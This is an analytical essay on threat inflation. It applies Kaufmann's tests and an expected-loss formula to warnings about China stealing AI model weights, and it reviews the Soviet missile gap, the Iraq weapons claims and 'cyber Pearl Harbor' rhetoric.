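# Cyber threat inflation and what it teaches about claims of AI theft

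## What threat inflation is and how to recognise it

Threat inflation is the presentation of a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. Political scientists study it mostly in foreign policy, where a government may want public alarm to build support for a war or a weapons purchase. The term came into popular use in the United States around the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and writers on computer security have since adopted it. It is now relevant to newer warnings that China is stealing, or will steal, the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from the American companies that build it. Some of those warnings may well be right, so it helps to have a definition that does not prejudge them.

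The political scientist Kaufmann (2004) gives the most exact definition of threat inflation in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*. He notes that threat assessments normally involve some ambiguity, so honest experts will differ. He counts a claim as inflated when it goes beyond the range that "disinterested experts would credit as plausible", or when the way the speaker argues shows one of three other signs.

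Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond the "scope and urgency" that a disinterested analysis would justify. This usefully separates the size of a danger from its timing, since a warning can be right about the size and badly wrong about the timing. Unlike Kaufmann's definition, it also requires that someone be trying to cause concern. The editors concede that many scholars, including some contributors to their book, find the definition imperfect.

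In a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, the defence analyst Benjamin Friedman defines inflation more loosely, as speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger. His example is a person who warns beginners on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches and tells them stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. Everything the person says is true, but they leave out the probability of an avalanche, which on that slope is close to zero. An expert who checked each statement separately would find none of them implausible, so Friedman's definition covers exaggeration that a check against the plausible range would miss. In practice, people often say "could" where they should give a probability.

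### Kaufmann's four tests

Kaufmann joins his four signs with "or", so any one of them is enough. In the invented examples below, a defence minister warns the public about a submarine that a neighbouring country is building.

1. The claim lies outside the plausible range. Independent naval engineers expect the submarine to be ready in four to ten years. The minister says that it will sail next spring.
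2. The speaker asserts the worst case on several points that have little to do with one another. The minister says that the submarine will be nearly silent, that its crew has already finished training, that the neighbour can afford twenty more, and that the neighbour's president is reckless. Each of these might be true, but the noise of a hull has no bearing on a president's temper.
3. The speaker applies a double standard to evidence. The minister accepts one defector's story that the submarine will carry nuclear missiles, and dismisses a shipyard inspection that found no launch tubes on the ground that inspectors can miss things.
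4. The argument is circular. The minister says that the neighbour must have a second, hidden submarine because it plans to attack, and that the hidden submarine proves the plan.

The test for unrelated worst cases rests on simple probability. Suppose the truth on each of the minister's four points is equally likely to be better or worse than the middle estimate. If the points are independent, all four will turn out worse about one time in sixteen. A briefing that describes every point as worse than the middle estimate could therefore be accurate, but it is suspicious, and more so as the list grows. It is less suspicious if the points share a cause. For example, a government that wants war may well train its crews early and borrow to pay for ships.

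These tests apply to a warning and the case made for it. They do not show whether the danger exists, because a circular argument can have a true conclusion and a careful analyst can be wrong.

### Lying, error and caution

A speaker can inflate a threat without lying, as on the ski slope, and can sincerely believe the inflated version. Thrall and Cramer describe psychological research on how people interpret ambiguous facts to fit their expectations, then keep their beliefs when new facts arrive. Scholars disagree about how much of the problem this explains. In a 2011 review of Thrall and Cramer's book, the political scientist Sarah Kreps contrasts Kaufmann, who holds that American officials chose their evidence on Iraq to suit a policy, with Robert Jervis, who thinks that nearly everyone misread the evidence in good faith. In his chapter for the Cato Institute, Friedman sides with Kaufmann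 and suggests that analysts are too quick to blame misperception, partly because it flatters them to think they can correct what leaders fail to see.

The disagreement matters more for correcting threat inflation than for recognising it. Better intelligence may fix an honest error, but it will do little to sway an official who has already chosen the policy. A reader can apply all four of Kaufmann's tests without deciding what the speaker privately believed, which outsiders seldom know.

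Caution is harder to separate from inflation. Kaufmann contrasts inflation with "ordinary conservatism", and the difference seems to be that a cautious official prepares for a bad case and describes it as one, while an inflator presents it as what will happen. Friedman admits that the line can be difficult to draw, especially when it is the speaker's job to warn. A forceful warning is not necessarily inflated, either. A paper on "threat politics" from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) distinguishes deliberate inflation from genuine emphasis on a threat to get people to act, and notes that on climate change even this emphasis has too often failed to produce action.

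### Who counts as disinterested

Both Kaufmann's definition and Thrall and Cramer's rely on a disinterested observer, and someone has to decide who qualifies. Friedman gives reasons to think such people are scarce in national security. Those who choose to study weapons tend to believe they are useful. Many think tanks depend on defence money, and many analysts hope for a post in a future administration. The facts about foreign threats come mostly from governments or people close to them, and secrecy shields official claims from scrutiny. People who doubt official claims have commitments too. The Cato Institute, for example, has long argued for a less active American foreign policy, and the finding that officials exaggerate threats helps its case.

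Thrall and Cramer's introduction sets out a deeper objection from realist scholars, who explain the behaviour of states by their search for security. Leaders cannot know an adversary's intentions, and the evidence can be read in many ways at the time, so it is usually clear only in hindsight which readings were implausible. On this view, what looks like inflation is usually a disagreement about how much weight to give the worst case.

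This objection most weakens the plausibility test, which needs a panel of neutral experts. It weakens the other three tests much less, because anyone with the text of a warning and the evidence behind it can check whether the speaker assumes the worst on every point, believes a defector more easily than an inspector, or uses a conclusion to prove itself. These three tests are more dependable when the experts have a stake, as they often do in AI.

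### Threats that people underestimate

Threats can also be understated. Friedman argues that security agencies promote the threats that suit their existing way of working and keep quiet about those that would force them to change it, so a new kind of danger may have few advocates at first. Kreps also warns that scholars who generalise from Iraq alone may expect inflation more often than it occurs.

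*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2025), reports a survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chances that various statements about world affairs were true, giving 63,130 answers in total. They were overconfident both about statements they believed and about statements they doubted. Statements they rated 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time, and statements they rated 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time.

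However, the two errors were not quite equal. In part of the study, Friedman asked some officials a question and asked others the reverse. For example, one group judged how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other judged how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to each pair should add up to 100 percent, but over 280 questions they added up to 110. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a claim might be true than how it might be false, and Friedman suggests that this may contribute to threat inflation. His surveys measured quick intuitions rather than finished intelligence work, so the size of the effect in a real assessment is uncertain.

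### A theft warning, step by step

A warning about AI theft has to specify what the thief takes. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) divides an AI company's valuable property into two categories, the models themselves and the algorithms, data and hardware used to make them. Toner leads a centre for technology and security policy at Georgetown University.

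Model weights are the file of numbers that training produces. Whoever holds the file can run the model, given suitable computers, and for a leading model it is probably several terabytes in size. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and know-how for building models. Some of them fit into a single sentence, and researchers carry them from one employer to the next in their heads. Training data is the material from which a model learns, including examples that people have written for the purpose at some expense. (Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, needs only access to those outputs and does not yield the weights.)

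"China will steal American AI" is several claims in one. Stealing a model's weights requires moving terabytes out of a guarded network, whereas someone can reveal an algorithmic secret in a conversation over lunch.

Once the object is clear, a warning about it breaks down into steps:

expected loss = P(attempt) × P(success if attempted) × P(useful if stolen) × loss

Here P stands for probability, and the loss is the harm done if the thief tries, succeeds and can use what was taken. The formula adapts one from the study of terrorism. In *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, proposed that the US government measure risk as expected annual harm, calculated from the probability of an attack, the probability that it does damage and the size of the damage. The formula for theft adds the probability that the thief can use what was taken,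 because a stolen file, unlike a bomb, does no harm until somebody uses it.

Suppose a company wants to know how much to worry about one foreign intelligence service over the coming year, and estimates the loss at $10 billion. All the figures in the table are invented.

| | Low guesses | Middle guesses | High guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(attempt) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| P(success if attempted) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
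| P(useful if stolen) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| All three together | 0.018 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Expected loss | $0.18 billion | $1 billion | $2.9 billion |

With the middle guesses, the chance of a harmful theft is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10. Raising each guess by 0.2 gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.29, nearly three times as much. A reviewer who checked the steps one at a time would accept them all, because if one reasonable expert can say 0.5, another can say 0.7. The exaggeration comes from choosing the higher guess at every step, which is why Kaufmann's test for unrelated worst cases matters so much for warnings of this kind. A determined sceptic could instead lower each middle guess by 0.2 and reach 0.018, about a sixteenth of the high figure.

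Ordinary bias would raise the estimate less than the table's high column does. If the answers to two mirrored questions add up to 110 percent instead of 100, that implies each answer is about five points too high. Adding five points to each of the middle guesses raises the overall estimate from 0.10 to roughly 0.14. That is still an increase of more than a third, and it can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

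Someone using the avalanche speaker's method would quote only the last term, the $10 billion. This in effect sets all three probabilities to 1 and makes the danger look ten times as large as the middle guesses imply.

The formula has limits, several of which can lead a careful user to underestimate the danger. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object that attackers, unlike earthquakes, choose when and where to strike and learn before they act. A patient attacker waits until the odds are good, so actual attempts succeed more often than the average state of the defences would suggest. For the same reason, the steps are not independent. A state that has the computers and engineers to exploit stolen weights has more reason to steal them, so an analyst who estimates how useful the weights would be to thieves in general will set the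 figure too low for the thieves most likely to try. Attackers can also try more than once. If one try succeeds with probability 0.4, at least one of three independent tries succeeds with probability 0.78, so "success if attempted" has to cover a whole year's campaign rather than a single intrusion.

A precise estimate can also mislead. RAND researchers note that policy analysts often rely on a best estimate even when it has a low probability of being correct, and they recommend working with several sets of estimates instead. For a theft warning, that means keeping all three columns of the table and asking anyone who cites only the right-hand column what evidence supports choosing each of its numbers over those in the other two.

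## How the missile gap and Iraq's weapons came to be believed

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in long-range nuclear missiles. In 2002 and early 2003 most Americans believed that Iraq was building nuclear weapons and that its president, Saddam Hussein, would eventually attack the United States. Both beliefs were wrong, and people with access to secret intelligence encouraged both. But the beliefs arose in different ways, so a theory that explains one well may explain the other badly.

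### From 500 bombers to 500 missiles

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) carries a nuclear warhead from one continent to another, and in the 1950s no defence could stop one after launch. The Soviet Union announced its first successful test in August 1957 and put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit that October. By December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The CIA's internal review, *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), describes this as the greatest overestimate of the period.

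The number 500 came from an earlier scare about bombers, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA. In July 1955 American attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 new long-range bombers. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many, that the factory worked two shifts and that a second factory would follow. They also believed that the Soviet Union meant to attack a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers, and their production figures seemed to match that number.

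CIA economists then looked at the serial numbers on the planes' tails. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. This meant the factory was building bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The economists won the argument, but only after Sputnik had raised fears of Soviet missiles. According to Kaplan, Air Force analysts kept their belief about Soviet aims and replaced their estimate of 500 bombers with one of 500 ICBMs.

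The first sign that the new forecast might be wrong was the small number of Soviet missile tests. By August 1958 the Soviets had fired only six ICBMs. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made the American Atlas missile, knew that a missile needed at least twenty test flights before anyone could rely on it, so six tests could hardly lead to hundreds of missiles within a few years. He concluded that the CIA was missing tests and took his case to Senator Stuart Symington, a critic of President Eisenhower's defence policy who hoped to become president himself. An intelligence committee under an Air Force colonel looked for the missing tests and found none. Over the next few months Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, and his staff concluded instead that the forecast was too high.

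### A forecast of 140 to 200, and four launchers

In February 1960 the agencies agreed on a lower forecast, the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. It predicted 140 to 200 ICBMs "on launcher", meaning in place and ready to fire, by mid-1961. The Army and Navy expected about 140 and the Air Force expected 185. No member of the board thought more than 200 was likely. The Air Force's forecast was above the majority's range only for later years. It expected 385 by mid-1962, compared with the majority's 250 to 350, and 640 by mid-1963, compared with 350 to 450.

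Nobody had yet found a Soviet launch site outside the test range. The forecast depended mainly on a judgement about what Soviet leaders wanted, which the analysts turned into a number by calculating how many missiles it would take to destroy American air bases and missile sites. The majority thought the Soviets would be content with a strong deterrent and some ability to strike first. The Air Force thought they wanted "decisive military superiority", so it forecast more missiles. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in a briefing note that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". The CIA review records that he would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt he had to because the weapon was so dangerous. The danger was a good reason to give a number, but it didn't help show which number was right.

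Money also influenced the estimates. A large Soviet force was an argument for a large American air force, and Bird and Bird find that the worst exaggerations came from the Air Force, the service most likely to benefit. The Army and Navy competed with it for the same budget, so low figures suited them, and CIA officers dismissed their estimates partly because this motive was so obvious. But those estimates were the least inaccurate, which suggests that knowing an analyst's interests is not enough to tell whether the analyst is wrong.

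Secrecy made the high estimates harder to correct. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors such as RAND, whose analysts then relied on Air Force figures. To be careful, they tested whether their conclusions would hold if the Soviets had only 150 or 250 missiles, but they did not know that some agencies were predicting 50. Eisenhower had better grounds for doubt, including photographs of Soviet territory taken by the U-2 spy plane, but he could not mention the flights in public. Meanwhile the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact.

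The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) shows that by June 1961 the agencies were reading the same evidence very differently. The majority estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. The Army and Navy estimated "a few", because the Soviet missile weighed more than 200 tonnes, used fuel that could not be stored in it and depended on railways. They thought American intelligence would have noticed any large effort to build launchers for it. The Air Force estimated at least 120, arguing that Soviet secrecy and incomplete photography would hide most of the sites. It added that even if some suspected sites were false, analysts would undoubtedly find others to replace them. On that assumption, no search could have lowered the estimate, which comes close to the circular reasoning in Kaufmann's fourth test.

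Satellite photographs ended the argument over the missile gap. The first successful American reconnaissance satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. By the summer of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that many suspected missile sites were either unrelated to missiles or in an early stage of construction. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, also reported that Khrushchev's boasts were a bluff. The September 1961 estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. CIA analysts who later reviewed the whole Soviet programme concluded that there had been four in mid-1961.

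| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles |
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| August 1960 | About 50 (Army and Navy) to about 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | "A few" (Army and Navy), 50–100 (majority), at least 120 (Air Force) |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Later CIA count | 4 |

The forecast of February 1960 was therefore too high by a factor of 35 to 50. The analysts were right that the Soviets could build ICBMs and eventually wanted a large force. But they missed a Soviet decision, probably made in 1958, to deploy only a few of the first, cumbersome model and wait for a better one. The Soviets had 38 launchers by mid-1962 and 91 by mid-1963, by which time the United States had been ahead for years.

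British analysts, who had very similar and perhaps the same raw intelligence, estimated the number of Soviet ICBMs more accurately than American analysts did. But their estimates of medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which threatened Britain most directly, were poor for most of the period. Different assumptions are a likelier explanation for the British success with ICBMs than greater skill, since a more skilful service should have done well on both kinds of missile. Better sources cannot explain it, because the two countries' intelligence was so similar. Analysts in each country seem to have filled gaps in the evidence with their own assumptions and been slow to change them, and the British assumptions happened to suit ICBMs better than the shorter-range missiles.

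### The four tests applied to Iraq

Kaufmann's article is mainly about the case for invading Iraq, which he argues shows all four signs of inflation. The nuclear claims most clearly fail the plausibility test. Vice President Dick Cheney said that Iraq would acquire nuclear weapons "fairly soon", but in the autumn of 2002 the CIA thought Iraq would need at least four to eight years to make enough material for a bomb. The British government thought Iraq would need at least five years, and could not make the material at all while sanctions remained effective.

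Officials also said that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to import were "only really suited" to a nuclear weapons programme, as parts for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Analysts at the Energy and State departments disagreed. Iraq had stopped using that alloy for centrifuges before 1991, and the tubes matched the mortar shell casings it had used for fifteen years.

The claim that nothing would deter Hussein also departed from earlier thinking. In 2000 Condoleezza Rice, who later became Bush's national security adviser, wrote that any Iraqi weapons of mass destruction would be unusable, because using them would bring "national obliteration". By 2002 the administration described Hussein as a madman who would take almost any risk to hurt the United States. In an estimate that October, however, intelligence agencies judged him unlikely to launch an unprovoked attack with such weapons.

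The best-known argument for the madman view came from outside the government. A book by the analyst Kenneth Pollack listed seven reckless decisions by Hussein. Kaufmann examines all seven and finds that none strongly supports the madman view. For example, Hussein underestimated Iran when he invaded it in 1980, but so did most of the major powers. This defence seems too generous, because a misjudgement can be reckless even if others share it, and Hussein had invaded two neighbours in ten years. Kaufmann has better evidence for the period after the 1991 Gulf War, when Hussein accepted the loss of part of northern Iraq and the destruction of his nuclear programme rather than fight the United States again.

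The test for unrelated worst cases applies to the administration's four main claims: that Hussein could not be deterred, that he was working with al-Qaeda, that he was close to having nuclear weapons, and that he already had chemical and biological ones. Some of these could have been true for the same reason, since an ambitious dictator might pursue several kinds of weapon. But how fast Iraq's uranium programme was moving had no bearing on whether a secular ruler would cooperate with religious militants who despised him, and officials gave the most alarming answer to both questions.

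Officials applied a double standard to the testimony of Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes until he defected in 1995. They cited his account of how Iraq had lied to inspectors but did not release his statement that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons. Their argument was also circular, because they offered Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had the weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

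Kaufmann's argument is harder to make for chemical and biological weapons, as he partly concedes. Factories for them can be small and mobile, Iraq had not cooperated with inspectors between 1991 and 1998, and many experts thought Iraq probably had active programmes. Here officials mainly exaggerated how certain they were. In September 2002 President George W. Bush stated as fact that Iraq possessed such weapons. In a report circulating at the time, the Defense Intelligence Agency said there was no reliable information on whether Iraq was producing or stockpiling chemical weapons.

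### Kaufmann's five explanations

Kaufmann asks why these claims survived open debate, which ought to expose bad arguments. His first explanation is that the administration changed the question. Before 2002, American officials mostly asked whether they could stop Iraq from attacking its neighbours, and most agreed that they could. The administration asked instead whether Hussein might attack Americans directly or help terrorists do so.

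The method works even if nobody changes their mind about the original question. Suppose that 60 of 100 legislators think the United States can contain Iraq, and 40 want to overthrow its government. The 40 are unlikely to win that argument, but if they warn about terrorists getting Iraqi weapons and 20 of the 60 find that risk intolerable, there is a majority for war. Kaufmann compares this to American politics before the Civil War. The party of commercial interests won only two of fifteen presidential elections between 1800 and 1856, then came to power when the separate issue of slavery split its opponents.

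Second, the White House controlled what the public could learn from secret intelligence. Shortly before Congress voted on the war in October 2002, the White House released part of an intelligence estimate but withheld forty caveats and dissents. In one, the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the claim about the tubes. The government did not declassify the dissents until July 2003, four months after the invasion.

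Third, people tend to believe a president on national security. When pollsters asked in December 2002 whom people would sooner trust, 52 percent chose the administration and 36 percent chose the international inspectors. That trust also let officials suggest things without stating them. Bush and others repeatedly mentioned Hussein and the 11 September 2001 attacks within a few words of each other. In various polls, 45 to 66 percent of Americans said Hussein had helped the attackers.

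The fourth explanation is that the press and the opposition mostly failed to challenge the claims. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002, and none of them questioned what the administration said about Hussein's intentions or the nuclear threat. When newspapers reported criticism, they usually gave the official claims at least equal weight. Politicians also had reason to fear looking weak, since it is hard to argue in public that a foreign enemy may be less hostile than people think.

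Finally, the shock of 11 September may have made people less sceptical, but Kaufmann's polling figures suggest that it was not enough by itself. Support for invading Iraq fell from 74 percent in November 2001 to about 50 percent by August 2002, as the shock wore off. The administration began its public campaign that month, giving people new reasons to be afraid, and support rose to 66 percent by March 2003.

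The campaign can explain only part of these figures. Half of the public supported an invasion before the campaign began, and some of the polls in which most Americans said Iraq already had weapons of mass destruction date from February and August 2002. The administration seems to have strengthened and directed a belief that many people already held. In *Selling the Market Short?*, Krebs and Kaufmann (2005) offered competing explanations of the role public debate played before the war.

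### Selling, special interests and honest error

Kaufmann describes deliberate selling. Benjamin Friedman agrees with him, but in his chapter for the Cato Institute he puts more weight on who gains from military programmes and who pays for them. A programme brings large benefits to a few organisations and costs each taxpayer a little. Ordinary citizens have little reason to make the effort to learn the truth about a foreign threat, so few check what those organisations tell them. Exaggeration meets strong resistance only when it threatens a rival interest of similar size.

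Friedman's theory fits the missile gap very well. The Air Force and Lanphier's company stood to gain from a large Soviet force, and the Army and Navy, which stood to lose, argued for low numbers. Their objections might have corrected the public debate, but they were in secret footnotes. The theory fits Iraq less closely. An organisation of Iraqi exiles with a concentrated interest in seeing Hussein fall did matter, and the American government paid its defectors for information. But no branch of the armed forces drove the case for war as the Air Force had driven the missile forecasts. The theory better explains why so few people resisted. Without a draft, and with the costs spread over taxes and debt, most Americans had little to lose.

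The third explanation, which Jervis favours, is honest error. It accounts for much of the missile gap. The CIA had no stake in buying bombers or missiles, and its analysts disproved the Air Force's bomber figures, yet they shared the Air Force's assumptions about Soviet aims and also overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. Official inquiries support the same explanation for Iraq. A Senate committee in 2004 and a presidential commission in 2005 both found serious faults in the intelligence agencies' work, and neither found evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements. Kaufmann, however, cites dozens of anonymous complaints by intelligence officials about such pressure.

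Friedman also distrusts findings of honest error because their usual remedy, better intelligence, threatens no powerful organisation. This is a reason to examine such findings carefully, but it does not show that they are wrong. For Iraq, both accounts are probably partly true. The State Department's dissent on the nuclear programme suggests that most of the agencies did believe Iraq had restarted it. But honest error does not explain why officials published the conclusions and held back the forty doubts.

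The missile gap also shows the limits of Kaufmann's second and third explanations. Eisenhower had a president's authority and controlled the secret evidence, and he doubted that the gap existed. He still could not stop the belief from spreading, because the intelligence that supported his doubts was too secret to use. Presidential power made the campaign over Iraq much more effective, but a threat can be inflated without it.

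### Missing information and ignored information

In 1960 no one in Washington knew how many ICBMs the Soviets had. Some evidence, such as the low rate of testing and the failure to find launch sites, suggested that the number was small, but a careful analyst could explain it away. Better intelligence collection settled the question about a year after the first successful reconnaissance satellite flight.

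Much of the evidence against a revived Iraqi nuclear programme existed before the war. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had dismantled the programme after 1991. They returned in late 2002, and by 7 March 2003 they had visited 141 sites and reported "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived it. The invasion began that month. More inspections might have helped resolve the real doubt about chemical and biological weapons, but officials already had the answer about the nuclear programme and rejected it.

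The corrections also had different effects. Four days after the September 1961 estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had been one of the most vocal in warning of a missile gap, wrote that the Soviets had well under 50 ICBMs. In early 2004, after months of fruitless searches in Iraq, 57 percent of Americans still believed that Hussein had weapons of mass destruction when the war began.

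## Warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor"

Satellites could photograph Soviet missile sites, but they can't measure a foreign government's ability to shut down a power grid through the grid's computers. Americans who warn of such an attack have often compared it to the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, the naval base in Hawaii where Japanese aircraft killed about 2,400 Americans in December 1941. A "cyber Pearl Harbor" would be a disruptive cyberattack, one that damages or disables systems through computer networks, severe enough to kill people and shock the country.

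A speaker who warns of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" implies several claims without giving evidence for any of them. In 1941 an enemy was planning an attack, the attack succeeded, thousands died, and officials had missed the signs. A listener who accepts the comparison may assume that all of this is true of the future attack too. The comparison also makes anyone who doubts the warning look like the officials whom Japan surprised. The speaker describes the loss vividly but leaves out the three probabilities in the formula for expected loss.

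### From 1991 to Panetta's speech

The security writer Winn Schwartau coined the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" while testifying before Congress in 1991, according to *Winn Schwartau*, a short biography in the Journal of Information Warfare. By the middle of the decade the White House was worried about such an attack. The McCrary Institute's *Reflections on Executive Order 13010* traces this concern to two incidents in 1994, an attack on computers at an Air Force laboratory and a theft in which Russian criminals moved more than $10 million out of Citibank. Both were serious, but neither was much like the attack on Pearl Harbor, as sceptics soon pointed out. *An Electronic Pearl Harbor*, in Issues in Science and Technology, described the government's evidence as "shaky at best" and the feared attacks as "only scenarios".

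The best-known use of the phrase came in October 2012, when Leon Panetta, then secretary of defence, spoke to business executives in New York (Panetta 2012, *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*). He warned of an attack that would cause "physical destruction and the loss of life", and one of his examples was foreign hackers derailing trains loaded with lethal chemicals. He also described the time as "a pre-9/11 moment" (*Panetta on cyber threats to the US*) and asked Congress for help. Members of Congress had spent much of that year arguing over three models for a cybersecurity law (World Politics Review, *Preparing the Legal Foundations for U.S. Cyberdefense*).

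Panetta could point to a recent case. A few months earlier, attackers had wiped or destroyed more than 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, which had to do business on paper. But wiping office computers is much less serious than derailing trains. Panetta was also vague about who might carry out the attack he feared. In prepared remarks quoted in the U.S. Army's *Panetta spells out DOD roles in cyberdefense* (2012), he said that "nation states or violent extremist groups" could do as much damage as the attacks of 11 September 2001. A large state and a small extremist group differ so much in skills and aims that no single probability could cover both.

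This vagueness was typical. *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Lawson and Middleton, 2019) traced how Americans used the analogy from 1991 until just before Russia interfered in the 2016 presidential election. Its meaning stayed largely the same for those 25 years: an attack on critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems, with catastrophic physical effects. Government officials did the most to spread the idea. They often left it unclear who would attack and often gave no evidence, and journalists repeated their claims uncritically. Because the study followed one phrase, it is much better evidence of who used the phrase and what they meant than of how far it influenced policy or how many officials described the danger in more careful terms.

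People have since used the phrase more loosely. In *The Russian 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' That Wasn't*, Lawson and Valeriano (2020) criticize commentators for applying it to the theft of US government personnel records in 2015 and the SolarWinds espionage campaign in 2020, neither of which caused death or destruction. A lawyer who had worked for President Trump also used it when falsely claiming that foreign countries had rigged voting machines.

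Some recent warnings use other images. MITRE (2025), a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, warns of attacks lasting weeks or months, in which an enemy changes tactics and causes one crisis after another. It recommends reviving parts of traditional civil defence. Its description of a long campaign is more useful than the image of a single surprise blow because it shows planners what they would have to cope with, but it doesn't show how likely such a campaign is.

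### Evidence that readers could not check

A year before Panetta's speech, Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb*, compared warnings about cyberattacks with the case for invading Iraq. They accepted that some of the dangers were real, but objected that officials and experts wanted new regulation and spending based on evidence the public could not examine.

Brito and Watkins criticize a 2008 report in which a commission chaired by two members of Congress said that the United States was losing a hidden battle in cyberspace. As evidence, the report listed cases of espionage and said that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Even an unskilled hacker can probe a computer, which Brito and Watkins compare to trying a doorknob to see whether the door is locked. Another official put the number of daily probes of the department's networks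 at 360 million. The two counts differ by a factor of several hundred or more, so they probably don't measure the same thing, and neither measures how likely a blackout is.

Their other main target was the 2010 bestseller *Cyber War*, by the former White House adviser Richard Clarke and Robert Knake. The book describes an attack in which government networks collapse, refineries explode, chemical plants release chlorine, airliners collide, trains derail, financial networks fail, gas pipelines blow up, the power goes out across the country, and satellites spin out of control. Several thousand people die. Clarke and Knake write that a hostile state could do this "in fifteen minutes".

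The scenario resembles Kaufmann's sign of unrelated worst cases. One attacker could cause all nine disasters, but would have to break into nine different kinds of system. If each attempt had an 80 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, all nine would succeed only about 13 percent of the time. A flaw in software that all nine systems use would raise that figure, and a long national blackout would be a catastrophe even if no trains derailed. Still, the full scenario is much less likely than any one part of it.

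Most of the verifiable evidence in *Cyber War* concerned denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with requests until it stops responding. Clarke and Knake themselves called these attacks primitive. They also suggested that a computer worm had helped cause the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and that hackers had caused one in Brazil in 2007. Official investigators found that no malicious software had contributed to the American blackout. Three separate investigations in Brazil found that soot and dust on power-line insulators had caused the blackout there.

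Clarke and Knake explained the lack of stronger evidence by saying that Russia was probably saving its best weapons for a conflict with NATO. This might be true, but it means the absence of serious attacks can never count against the warning. Air Force analysts argued similarly in 1961 that Soviet secrecy would hide most of the missile sites they could not find.

Brito and Watkins also show how repetition can make a claim seem better supported. In April 2009 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing anonymous intelligence officials, reported that foreign spies had penetrated the American power grid. That July the chairwoman of a House subcommittee quoted the article at a hearing, and in 2010 a *New York Times* reviewer cited it in support of Clarke and Knake. A reader might have counted a newspaper, a legislator and a book as three sources, when all of them may have depended on the same few officials.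 Similarly, in 2002 Vice President Cheney went on television and cited a newspaper story, which came from his own administration, about Iraq's aluminium tubes. The claims about the grid, by contrast, could spread without anyone coordinating them, because each person only had to trust the one before.

Brito and Watkins offer Stuxnet as an example of better evidence. Researchers discovered the computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, in 2010. Anyone with the skill could examine the code to see what it did. Stuxnet proved that software could destroy industrial equipment, but not that anyone was likely to use such software on an American power station.

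Public verification is a sensible condition for new regulation but too strict a test of whether a danger exists, because governments have good reasons to hide some of what they know. American agencies have since publicly described Chinese intrusions into critical infrastructure. Those disclosures make the 2009 report of spies in the grid more believable than it looked in 2011, but they don't confirm Clarke and Knake's further claim that China had left destructive programs there.

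### Who stood to gain

Analysts expected the US government to spend $10.5 billion a year on information security by 2015. Large weapons makers such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing had opened cybersecurity divisions as other defence spending came under pressure. Mike McConnell, one of the most prominent people warning of cyberwar, had run the National Security Agency (NSA) and was by then a vice president of Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor.

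Politicians wanted the money too. When the Air Force was choosing a site for a new Cyber Command, communities in 18 states competed for it. Bossier, Louisiana, began building an $11 million bomb-resistant "cyber fortress" with a moat. The command went to Maryland, whose governor predicted more than 21,000 jobs.

These interests help explain why alarming claims met so little resistance in Congress, but a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. The critics had commitments too. Brito and Watkins worked at the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, and much of their article argues against regulating the internet.

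### What the intelligence agencies said in 2015

In February 2015 the intelligence agencies contradicted the catastrophic view, which they should have supported if official warnings simply followed official interests. Clapper (2015), then the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the chance of any one attacker causing a catastrophe was "remote" for the time being. The agencies expected a continuing series of low-to-moderate attacks rather than a "Cyber Armageddon" that would disable the country's whole infrastructure. Just Security, a legal and policy website, read this forecast as an attempt to change the debate. Clapper used the same words about catastrophe that September in *Worldwide Cyber Threats* (2015).

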